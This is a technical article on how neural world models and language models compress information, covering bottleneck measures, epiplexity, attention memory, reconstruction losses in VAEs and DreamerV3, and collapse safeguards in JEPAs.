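Suppose there are four reference points and the activations as a whole are spread evenly over them. Their entropy is 2 bits, or 1 after scaling. If the activations for each word are spread evenly over only two of the points, their entropy is 1 bit, or 0.5 after scaling. I(X;Z) is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

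Long contexts rarely repeat, so the labels were short runs of tokens, called n-grams. The input label X was the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it. The output label Y was the run of tokens that came next, equal in length to X. In "the cat sat on the mat", the two-token labels at "sat" are "cat sat" and "on the". Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. They score a model by dividing expressivity by complexity, and treat a score of 1 as optimal compression.

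They applied this to OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training, using 10,000 samples of web text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, complexity and expressivity both rose early on. As its next-token loss levelled off, complexity measured with single-token labels fell while expressivity held steady. With three- and four-token labels, both fell. The 32-billion-parameter model also expanded and then compressed.

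The 1-billion-parameter model expanded but failed to compress. It oscillated for much of training and drifted slowly away from the optimal score. It also devoted more of its representation to the current token and less to the context than the larger models did. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

The amount of training data seems to matter too. Pythia, an older family of models, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed, but the 6.9-billion-parameter one was still expanding late in training.

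Across 47 finished models from six families, the team compared these measures with average scores on six benchmarks:

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the information in a model's activations about which of two responses human raters preferred. It predicted benchmark scores better than closeness to optimal compression did. On the instruction-following benchmark, preference information had a modest correlation with scores (0.39), while closeness to optimal compression had almost none (0.07). What a model retains may therefore matter more than how efficiently it compresses. But the preferred responses were often the more accurate ones, which could explain part of the correlation between preference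 information and scores.

These are correlations, and better data or a better training recipe could improve both compression and scores. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* comes closer to testing causation. It changes training so that a model switches between memorising and compressing, and reports better generalisation. It also finds that ordinary pretraining alternates between the two repeatedly rather than changing phase only once.

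A score of 1 is also only an upper limit. The true bottleneck curve can lie well below it, so even the best possible summary may score less than 1. For the walker on five positions, the three-class summary held 1.37 bits about the past and gave 0.22 bits about the next move. It would score 0.16, although no smaller summary predicts that move as well. A low score therefore does not show that a model compresses badly. A score near 1 would show that it compresses well if X covered everything the model had read, but here X covers at most four tokens, and earlier words can also help predict what follows.

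The short labels leave out much of what a world model needs to track, such as the colour of a drawer mentioned 200 words earlier. Averaging over layers also hides differences between the layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that entropy falls towards the middle layers and rises again towards the output.

The older objection about measurement also still applies, because the reference points act as bins. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases with 50 points instead of 100 and with two other datasets, so the phases are less likely to be an artifact of those choices. However, their method ignores the lengths of the activation vectors.

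Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models retain only the information relevant to their training objective. That is hard to reconcile with how much probes can recover from a model's activations. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a particular object was present in scenes of three to ten objects. Although the models only had to answer yes or no, linear probes of their hidden layers recovered almost every other property tested, including the colours and number of the background objects. The probes were less accurate about where the target object was.

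Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that transformers carry information from layer to layer through residual connections, which tend to prevent compression. A general-purpose model may also need details for later questions that are irrelevant to the current one. The activations can therefore become less varied on average, as Conklin and colleagues measured, while most individual details remain decodable.

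## Detail that is costly to predict

A model can waste capacity on details that it cannot predict or that are of no use to predict. Suppose a robot's camera films a table. A television in the corner shows static, which cannot be predicted from earlier frames. Smoke from a candle follows physical laws, but small errors in measuring the air grow until the forecast is useless. A train passes outside the window every ten minutes, and a model can learn to predict it, but the train has no bearing on the robot's work.

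No amount of data or computation lowers the loss on the static. Finer measurement and more computation would lower the loss on the smoke, but the amount of both required would grow rapidly. Learning the timetable lowers the loss on the train, but it uses up capacity and does not help the robot.

### The same bits for two observers

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a long output. If it turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, only 2^128 outputs are possible, so the output's entropy is at most 128 bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed, find the one that reproduces the bits so far, and predict the rest with certainty. At a billion billion seeds per second, the search could take ten trillion years. If the generator is secure, an observer who cannot recover the seed does no better than guessing, and needs about a million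 bits to record the output.

Finzi and colleagues define information relative to an observer's computing budget. Take all programs P that run within time T and assign probabilities to the data X, and let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible data. This is the earlier two-part code with a time limit. Its two parts get separate names:

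epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity measures how much structure the observer can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a secure generator and an observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. The observer therefore needs nearly a million bits to record the million-bit output and learns almost nothing from it. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

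Transformers can predict the output of weaker generators. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained them on linear congruential generators, which multiply the previous number by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder after dividing by a modulus m. The transformers learned to predict these sequences for moduli up to 2^32. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) used a harder family that scrambles the result before output. The number of outputs a transformer had to see before it reached 90% accuracy grew as √m, so quadrupling m doubled the number.

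### Structure and noise from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues' main experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells containing 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Transformers received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
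| 15 | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

Each of the three rules takes eight bits to specify. The difficulty of rule 30 comes from applying it many times. In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict the result of applying rule 30 for eight steps, but showed a persistent excess loss when working backwards from the result.

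The computing budget also affects what a model learns. With rule 54, models that predicted only the final row seemed to learn a growing catalogue of moving patterns and their collisions. Models that had to write out every fourth row along the way did worse on small budgets. Above a certain budget, they did better and had much shorter descriptions, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself.

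Chaotic motion is determined by its starting point but is hard to forecast because small errors grow quickly. In the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air convection, errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each "Lyapunov time", which loses 1.44 bits of precision. A starting position known to 10 bits therefore becomes useless for prediction after about seven Lyapunov times. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state after 30 Lyapunov times. The model did about equally well with and without the starting position, but it still learned the overall distribution of states, which forms a butterfly shape.

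Most of the information in images is also effectively random for a small model. Finzi and colleagues put the share at an estimated 99% or more for CIFAR-5M, a dataset of small pictures, and models with up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity of the data they compared.

Epiplexity counts the train's timetable as structure whether or not it is relevant. An encoder trained to make its latent states predictable can drop the static, but that objective does not favor dropping the train. A model trained to predict reward can drop both.

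### Averaging the possibilities

When a model has to produce an image despite its uncertainty, the training loss determines what it should show. Suppose a pixel will be white (1) with probability q and black (0) otherwise, and the model predicts brightness p. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of the expected squared error with respect to the prediction p is 2(p − q), which is zero when p = q, so the best prediction is the pixel's mean brightness, q. The mean is also the best prediction for any other quantity, because the expected squared error equals the variance plus (p − mean)², and the model cannot change the variance.

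Suppose a ball one pixel wide is equally likely to land on either of two pixels:

| Prediction | Error if it lands left | Error if it lands right | Expected error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in each pixel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ball on the left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No ball | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a one-pixel ball of brightness 1 is equally likely to go left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error shows two half-bright balls, which can never happen. Predicting a fully bright ball on one side has the same expected error as leaving the ball out. If the ball were equally likely to land on any of 100 pixels, the best prediction would have a brightness of 0.01 everywhere and an expected squared error of 0.0099 per pixel, compared with 0.01 for an empty image. The model would then gain almost nothing by representing the ball.

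When the decoded image is blurred, the latent state may still represent both possible positions, with the decoder averaging them.

### Drawing one possibility at random

A model can also sample one possibility. Dreamer agents include random draws in their latent states. A diffusion decoder starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, so different noise gives different images. Either method can produce one sharp ball, on the left in some rollouts and on the right in others.

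Squared error on the finished image discourages drawing details at random. If a value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a random draw with the correct odds is wrong half the time, so its expected squared error is 0.5, twice the 0.25 from predicting the mean. Models that draw at random therefore need a training method that rewards matching the distribution of images.

When a user opens a door for the first time, a video model has to invent a plausible room behind it. The model may then have to remember every detail it invented, because showing a different room when the user returns is an error, however realistic that room looks. For this reason, *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) requires a revisited scene to match its original appearance.

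### Looking the detail up

A detail that is unpredictable when it first appears can be easy to predict when it repeats. If a random string appears twice in a text, a model that can look up the first copy can predict the second with almost no loss. Unless the model has memorised the string in its weights, it must retrieve the string from the context.

Standard (softmax) attention stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The model compares a query vector with all the keys and retrieves mostly the values whose keys match best. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the text. A recurrent state has a fixed size, and with b bits it can distinguish at most 2^b strings. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while models with a fixed-size state cannot copy arbitrarily long strings.

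Linear attention is a recurrent alternative that adds every key and value to one matrix:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

A query q then retrieves Σ (q·k_i) v_i, the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Suppose the matrix holds two key-value pairs and the query equals the first key, which has length 1. If the keys are perpendicular, the model retrieves v₁ exactly. If their dot product is 0.5, it retrieves v₁ + 0.5v₂, the same kind of interference as in superposition.

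Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much such a state can hold. They gave small models random pairs of tokens and later asked for the second token of each pair. The models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. The number of parameters and the arrangement of the state mattered much less than its size. A single layer of the size used in their language models recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs when trained for the task.

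Their language models did not make good use of this capacity. The researchers gave models with about 340 million parameters the same passage twice in a row and measured how often they correctly predicted the next token in the second copy. With 2,048-token passages, a softmax attention model was right 95.4% of the time and a DeltaNet model 56%. DeltaNet is a kind of linear attention that can overwrite old values. At 4,096 tokens, the DeltaNet model scored about 50%, roughly what it scored without seeing the passage first. Training it to copy raised this score to 99.8% without changing the size of its state, though its accuracy without the passage fell to 22.4%.

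Training on ordinary text does little to teach models this skill. Only 1.7% of tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's web text completed a rare word pair that had appeared earlier in the same context. During the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated some sentences and gave extra weight to tokens that benefited from a long context. Linear models then predicted distant repeats as well as a softmax model with standard training, though their general predictions became slightly worse. The linear models had therefore been losing details they had room to keep. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) conjectures that most such failures come from gaps in training, as long as the details fit in the state.

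Many recent models combine recurrent layers with standard attention. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gave such models a context, then erased either the attention cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. It concludes that the models cannot retrieve specific items from the recurrent state.

A transformer that keeps only its most recent tokens can behave somewhat like a recurrent network. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) limited five models to a cache of 512 tokens and asked them for a secret code with four possible answers. Just after the code's own entry left the cache, accuracy ranged from 32% for the smallest model to 100% for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. The activations of later tokens must have carried information about the code. When the code had left the cache and was at least 512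 tokens away from the instruction that identified it, Glimmer averaged 62.9% and three of the other models were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Memory in interactive video models

Interactive video models face the same choice when a user turns the camera away and back. SANA-WM compresses its history into a fixed-size state. For each chunk of video, the state changes by

S_i = S_{i−1}A_i + B_i

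where B_i is the new information and A_i determines what happens to the old. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HLA-WM*, followed a scene from chunk 3 until the camera returned at chunk 35. By their measure, the influence of the original scene had fallen to 0.0416, equivalent to losing about 9% with each chunk. The chunks in between showed mostly other places, but each one still weakened the memory.

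To remedy this, Chen and colleagues stored a compact summary of every chunk and rebuilt the state from the chunks whose camera views overlapped the current one. The method made revisited scenes more consistent without retraining and used a twelfth of the memory of a full attention cache. The improvement was modest. Before a separate refinement stage, the average pixel error on a revisit still corresponded to about a third of the full brightness range, though errors in camera position may account for some of that.

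In *WorldMemBench*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine video models by turning the camera away and back up to three times. They scored each return against the first view on scales from 0 to 1. The average score for objects' appearance fell by 0.229 between the first and third returns. Each new segment builds on earlier generated video, so errors accumulate.

They also gave one model, LingBot-World-v2, three kinds of access to its history:

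| Access | Object appearance | Human identity | Final state of events | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.564 | 0.534 | 0.592 | 322 |
| Recent video and chunks with a similar view | 0.531 | 0.547 | 0.675 | 263 |
| Recent video only | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.600 | 260 |

Choosing what to look up worked about as well as keeping everything and much better than keeping only recent video. Many details were inconsistent even when everything was kept, so limited storage is not the only cause.

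Looking up an old view is also not enough if the scene should have changed since, as when a candle burns down off camera. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, HY-WorldPlay had the best scores for preserving people, objects and places, but it started only 31.7% of the required events. LingBot-World did best on events but much worse on objects' appearance. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), most memory systems store what was visible, and only a few explicitly model what changes off screen.

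Commercial systems have improved but still have this problem. Google's Genie 4, released in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (gen-ai.news, 2026). *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can drift.

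### The noisy-television problem

Unpredictable detail can also affect which data a model learns from. Some agents explore by using their world model's prediction error as a reward, which leads them to seek situations the model predicts badly. This works while the errors come from things the model can still learn. But static on a television stays unpredictable, so the agent can get the most reward by watching it indefinitely.

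*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested this in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always showed the same pattern, and the other half showed 200 new random bits on every visit. The best prediction for a random bit is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the smallest possible error on a random cell is √(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the world model of an agent rewarded for prediction error still had an average error of 7.114 on the cells with fixed patterns, so it had learned almost nothing about the predictable half of the grid.

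One remedy is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the prediction error falls. If the error on a fixed pattern drops from 7 to 3, the reward is 4. Once the model predicts 0.5 for every random bit, its error on the static stays at 7.07, so the reward there is zero. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases its exploration method on this property but describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

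Rewarding progress also steers an agent away from secure pseudorandom output, which its model cannot learn to predict. The agent is still rewarded for learning the timetable of the train outside the window, because that improves its predictions.

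## Models trained to reconstruct images

Many world models learn what to put in the latent state by reconstructing each image from it. The training loss compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel, so a detail survives if leaving it out would cause enough pixel error. This method needs no labels or rewards, but it can favour a patterned wall over the ball that an agent has to hit.

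### Distortion plus rate

The standard design is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over latent codes. Its decoder takes a code z drawn from that distribution and assigns probabilities p(x|z) to possible images. Training minimises

loss = E[−ln p(x|z)] + KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

where E averages over the draws of z, and p(z) is a prior, a distribution over codes that does not depend on the image. The first term is the distortion, which is high when the decoder's images are unlike the original. The second is the rate, a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the bits passed through the latent code.

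If the prior is uniform over 16 codes and the encoder assigns each image to exactly one of them, the rate is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the encoder gives every image the same distribution as the prior, the rate is zero and the code contains no information about the image. The average rate over images is an upper bound on the mutual information between image and code. The objective is therefore close to an information bottleneck whose target is the image.

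If the decoder treats each pixel's brightness as a bell curve with variance σ² around its prediction, then

distortion = (sum of squared pixel errors) / 2σ² + constant

With σ² = ½, one unit of squared error costs as much as 1.44 bits of rate. (Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.)

### Area and contrast, but not importance

Leaving out a detail that covers A pixels, each differing from its surroundings by c, adds about A × c² to the squared error. A 2×2-pixel ball in a 64×64 frame covers 4 of 4,096 pixels, or about 0.1%. Even if the ball is white on black (c = 1), leaving it out adds only 4 to the squared error.

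Suppose the ball is equally likely to be at any of the 1,953 positions in the dark lower half of the frame. A wall with a faint brick pattern fills the upper half. Each wall pixel is 0.1 lighter or darker than the wall's average, and the pattern shifts between 16 equally likely offsets as the camera moves.

| Detail | Squared error if left out | Value in bits | Bits to encode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick pattern | 20.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
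| Ball | 4 | 5.8 | 11 |

The loss is lowest when the model encodes the bricks and leaves out the ball, even if the agent's whole task is to hit the ball. Halving σ² doubles both values, which would be just enough to justify encoding the ball, but it would also justify encoding many other small details irrelevant to the task.

The bricks take up bits in the latent code only because they shift. The decoder can store an unchanging background in its weights, so the latent code doesn't need to include it. Reconstruction therefore wastes the most latent capacity when irrelevant parts of the scene keep changing.

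### Wall bricks and road tiles

An early system, described in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), showed errors of both kinds. It used one VAE for a car-racing game and another for a scene from the shooting game Doom, each trained on frames from 10,000 runs of random play. The VAEs encoded each frame as 32 numbers for racing and 64 for Doom, and neither had access to rewards.

In Doom, where the agent has to dodge fireballs, the VAE reproduced detailed brick patterns on the side walls that were irrelevant to the task. In the racing game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles, even though the agent earns reward by driving over as many of them as possible. Ha and Schmidhuber concluded that unsupervised learning cannot identify what will be useful for a later task.

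Both agents succeeded despite the errors. The racing agent averaged 906 points over 100 races, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The Doom agent survived for about 1,100 time steps, well above the required 750, although its VAE did not always get the number of monsters right. The bricks and tiles came from separate models, so the example does not show that encoding one detail kept a model from encoding another.

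### What each term in DreamerV3 protects

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trains the encoder, dynamics model and decoder together and adds reward prediction. Its latent state combines a recurrent memory h_t with a random code z_t, which depends on the memory and the current image. The loss at each step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

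L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

where x_t is the image, r_t is the reward and c_t records whether the episode continues. The image term protects visible details according to their area and contrast. The reward term protects whatever helps predict the current reward, however small it looks, and the continuation term protects signs that the episode is ending.

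The reward term may be too weak to make the model retain a small object. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and DreamerV3 adds up the errors on all of them, whereas the reward is a single number. In Pong, reward arrives only when someone scores, so for most of a rally the ball's position has no effect on the current reward.

L_dyn and L_rep both measure the rate. They compare the encoder's distribution over codes, q(z_t | h_t, x_t), with the dynamics model's forecast from memory alone, p(z_t | h_t):

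L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the marked part as fixed. L_dyn therefore changes the forecast to match the codes, and L_rep changes the codes to make them easier to forecast. L_rep pushes the encoder to drop unpredictable detail, but only weakly, because its weight is 0.1.

Because the forecast replaces the VAE's fixed prior, the rate counts only information that could not be predicted from the past. In the earlier example, encoding the ball's position takes 11 bits when it first appears. If the ball then moves steadily and the dynamics model has learned to track it, encoding each later position takes almost no bits. DreamerV3 is therefore more likely than a VAE that encodes every frame separately to retain a small object that moves predictably.

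The max(1, ...), a technique called free bits, removes the pressure to reduce the divergence once it falls below 1 nat. Without it, training could reach a solution in which the codes are trivial to predict but contain too little information about the images. According to Hafner and colleagues, earlier models needed the weight on the rate tuned for each environment. Complex 3D scenes needed a high weight to remove irrelevant detail, while games in which single pixels matter needed a low one. Free bits and a small L_rep let DreamerV3 use the same settings for both.

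### Small objects as a test

If pixel area determines what a model keeps, shrinking an important object should hurt a reconstruction-based agent. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five modified tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. The ball that the agent has to swing into a cup was shrunk to a twelfth of its original size, and the target for a two-link arm was shrunk to a third.

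Their agent keeps most of DreamerV3's design but trains without a pixel decoder. The two agents performed about equally well on 20 standard tasks, but DreamerV3 did substantially worse on the five tasks with small objects. Because both agents received images of the same tiny objects, the gap is good evidence that the training objective matters, though Morihira and colleagues used the official code for DreamerV3 and their own code for the other agent.

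### Discrete codes and DIAMOND

Small details can also disappear because a latent code has too few possible values. Many world models, including DreamerV3, use discrete codes, which help stop errors from building up over a long rollout. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) argued in *Diffusion for World Modeling* that this compression can lose visual details that matter to an agent, such as a distant traffic light. Adding more codes preserves more detail but takes more computation.

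DIAMOND generates each new frame in pixels by diffusion, given a few recent frames and actions, without compressing the image into a code. Agents trained entirely inside such models were tested on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, DIAMOND's agents averaged 1.46, compared with 1.10 for DreamerV3 and 1.05 for IRIS, which turns images into discrete tokens.

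| Game | DIAMOND | DreamerV3 | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,699 | 932 | 854 |
| Breakout | 133 | 31 | 84 |
| Road Runner | 20,673 | 15,565 | 9,615 |
| Frostbite | 274 | 909 | 259 |
| Bank Heist | 20 | 649 | 53 |

Alonso and colleagues also trained DIAMOND and IRIS on the same 100,000 frames of expert play and compared the videos they generated. Over four frames of Asterix, IRIS turned an enemy into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again. In Breakout, the bricks and score it generated changed inconsistently, and in Road Runner it drew the small rewards on the road in some frames but not others. DIAMOND's frames had none of these errors. Each error affected only a few pixels, but an agent that cannot distinguish enemies from rewards will learn the wrong behaviour.

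The scores in the first three games fit the argument about visual detail. But the models differ in more than discretisation, and DIAMOND scored much lower than DreamerV3 in Frostbite and Bank Heist. DIAMOND also had a short memory, because its only record of the past was those few recent frames. In a larger version trained on the shooting game Counter-Strike, walking up to a wall could cause the model to generate a different weapon or part of the map.

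A high game score is also weak evidence that a world model keeps small objects. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced a DIAMOND agent that won at Pong with an average score of 19.7 out of 21. They froze its world model and trained a new agent from scratch inside it. The new agent averaged −9.6 in the real game, where the worst possible score is −21. New agents trained inside the frozen models of four other agents, including DreamerV3, also played much worse than the originals. One explanation is that the original agents kept correcting their models with fresh data from the real game, so the models never had to be reliable on their own. Experiments that froze the models earlier in training only partly supported this explanation.

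### Giving the ball more weight

Lu and colleagues then changed how much the ball counts in the loss. They used an image-segmentation model to mark the ball's pixels in 100,000 recorded steps of Pong, and added a second reconstruction loss:

L_ball = (sum of squared errors on the ball's pixels) / (number of ball pixels)

Dividing by the ball's own area makes a small ball count as much as a large one. If a model leaves out a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels, the average squared error over a 64-by-64 frame is about 0.001, while L_ball is 1. With the weight of 0.1 that the researchers chose for DreamerV3, the new loss adds about a hundred times as much as the old one for the same mistake.

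They trained five types of world model with and without L_ball, froze them, and trained new agents on the images they generated. The average scores in the real game were:

| World model | Without L_ball | With L_ball |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The improvement in four of the five models suggests that the ball had been getting too little weight. The exact gains are less certain, because each average covers only three training runs and the researchers used the same scores to choose the weight on L_ball. STORM's main problem was that it responded poorly to the player's actions, which a sharper ball does not fix. The method also requires someone to specify in advance which object matters, and it does not suit rules or physical mechanisms that have no location in the image.

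In *Small Features Matter*, Ikram, Christ and colleagues (2025) keep DreamerV3's reconstruction loss and add a loss for predicting how the encoder's own features change over time. This method does not require choosing an object by hand, and errors in feature space need not be proportional to an object's area in pixels. The researchers report better world models and better agents on Atari 100k and on the Distracting Control Suite, which puts moving natural images behind simulated robots.

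### Choosing what enters the encoder

Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, filter the image before DreamerV3 encodes it. Their method works in four steps:

1. A small network reads the previous latent state and gives each cell of an 8-by-8 grid over the image a probability of being relevant.
2. The system draws a random mask from these probabilities and darkens the cells with low values. It also passes the mask to the encoder, which could otherwise confuse a darkened cell with a dark object.
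3. The decoder reconstructs only the masked image, so the latent state has no need to hold what the mask removed.
4. A penalty on the total area kept encourages small masks, and an additional network has to work out the agent's last action from the change between encoded frames.

Predicting the action (an "inverse-dynamics" objective) stops the mask from hiding everything, because a blank image contains no information about what the agent did. On a task with a running cheetah, the masks concentrated on the legs.

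The researchers compared the two systems on six control tasks, with plain backgrounds and with a new random photograph behind the robot at every step:

| Average score | TaskSense | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Six tasks, plain background | 708 | 777 |
| Six tasks, random photographs | 490 | 397 |
| Walker Run, plain background | 474 | 724 |
| Walker Run, random photographs | 531 | 286 |

Islam and Huber describe TaskSense as matching DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds, but it scored about a third lower on Walker Run. Filtering seems to remove some useful information and to be worthwhile only when the background is distracting. Even with filtering, TaskSense failed on two tasks when the backgrounds were random photographs, as did DreamerV3. On Cartpole Swingup, for example, TaskSense's score fell from 865 to 140.

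In tests on two of the tasks, returning the decoder to full-image reconstruction reduced performance less than removing the action prediction or the randomness in the mask. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing the encoder's input, and less from changing the reconstruction target. That choice rests on the assumption that whatever helps predict the agent's actions is what matters for the task. A distant hazard that the agent cannot affect might matter a great deal but help little in predicting the agent's last action.

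### The case for reconstruction

Despite these weaknesses, reconstruction provides a detailed training signal when rewards are rare. DreamerV3, for example, learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft. Its rewards were tied to a sequence of 12 items, but episodes lasted up to 36,000 steps, and every step provided an image to reconstruct.

Hafner and colleagues tested how much this signal contributes by blocking different losses from shaping the latent state. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. Morihira and colleagues found that a version of Dreamer with no decoder and no other visual objective also performed poorly.

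Reconstruction also discourages representation collapse. If the encoder gave every image the same code, the decoder could do no better than draw the average image, and the error would be large whenever the scenes differed substantially. This protection is weaker when images differ only slightly. If every image showed only the 2-by-2 ball on a black background, the VAE in the earlier example would get its lowest loss with a code that carried no information about the image.

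Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee good control, however. In controlled comparisons, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* that neither accurate reconstruction nor features from a pretrained vision model were enough for robot policies to learn well. They instead train a compact latent state using only the errors in predicted actions, while a world model learns how that state changes.

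Tying the latent state to one task makes it harder to reuse. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training their VAE together with a model that predicts rewards, so it would focus on the parts of the image relevant to the task, but warned that the VAE might then need retraining for each new task. The bricks in Doom were useless for dodging fireballs, but an agent that later had to navigate by the walls could need them.

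## Models trained to predict their own representations

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, learns by predicting the latent state of an image instead of its pixels. If the latent state omits a brick pattern, a VAE's reconstruction error increases, but a JEPA's prediction error may not. The main difficulty is that a JEPA produces its own prediction targets, and the easiest ones to predict can contain very little information about the world.

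### Measuring error in latent space

A JEPA has an encoder f and a predictor g. The encoder turns the context, which is what the model has observed, into a latent state. The same encoder, or a slowly updated copy of it, also encodes the target, which may be the next frame or a hidden part of the same image. The predictor estimates the target's latent state from the context's. For consecutive frames x_t and x_{t+1}, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the loss as

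L = E‖g(f(x_t)) − f(x_{t+1})‖² + λR

where R is a penalty that prevents collapse and λ is its weight. In models for agents, the predictor also receives the action.

Training can lower the prediction error by improving the predictor or by changing the encoder so that its outputs are easier to predict. Suppose a video shows a steadily moving ball and a television showing static. The encoder outputs two numbers, the ball's position and the brightness of one pixel of static, which is +1 or −1 at random. The predictor can learn the ball's motion, but its best guess for the static is 0, which gives a squared error of 1. If the encoder drops the static, the error falls to zero.

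The error would also be zero if the encoder discarded the ball along with the static. Shrinking the encoder's outputs lowers the error as well, since halving them turns the static into ±½ and cuts its error to ¼. Without the penalty R, an encoder that gives every image the same latent state has the lowest possible loss.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses the term "complete collapse" for a model that gives every input the same latent state. In dimensional collapse, the latent states still differ, but they vary along only some of the available dimensions. For example, in a model of a moving ball, all the numbers in a latent state might be copies of the ball's horizontal position.

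### Safeguards against collapse

One common safeguard is a slow-moving target encoder. If θ stands for the encoder's weights and ξ for those of the copy that encodes the targets, each training step updates the copy by

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.99, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current encoder at each step. A stop-gradient on the copy's output prevents training from lowering the error by directly moving the target towards the prediction. According to *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026), the V-JEPA models, including V-JEPA 2, use stop-gradient targets. These models train first on unlabelled video and then on the desired task.

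Using a slow-moving copy of the encoder as the target does not explicitly require the encoder to keep any information about its input. If the encoder and its copy both output the same constant, the loss is zero, so the method works only if training avoids this collapsed solution. Balestriero and LeCun criticise safeguards of this kind for allowing collapse and for being sensitive to training settings.

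VICReg instead adds two penalties. Its variance term penalises latent dimensions that vary too little between inputs, and its covariance term penalises correlations between dimensions, which discourages them from duplicating one another (*Weight-Space Physics*, 2026).

These penalties can still miss a degenerate latent space. Suppose one latent number, a, follows a bell curve with variance 1, and a second equals a or −a with equal probability. Each has variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so both penalties are zero even though every point lies on one of two crossed lines.

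Balestriero and LeCun's regulariser, SIGReg, can detect this pattern. It draws random directions through the latent space, projects a batch of latent states onto each one, and penalises any departure from a standard bell curve. In the example, the sum of the two numbers is exactly zero half the time, so a projection along the diagonal has a spike that a bell curve lacks. If the projections match that curve in every direction, the latent states follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions, so the encoder has to use every dimension.

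They chose this distribution because it provably minimises certain errors of simple probes when the later task is unknown. For linear probes, the proof compares latent spaces that have the same features but different geometries, so it does not show which features an encoder should keep.

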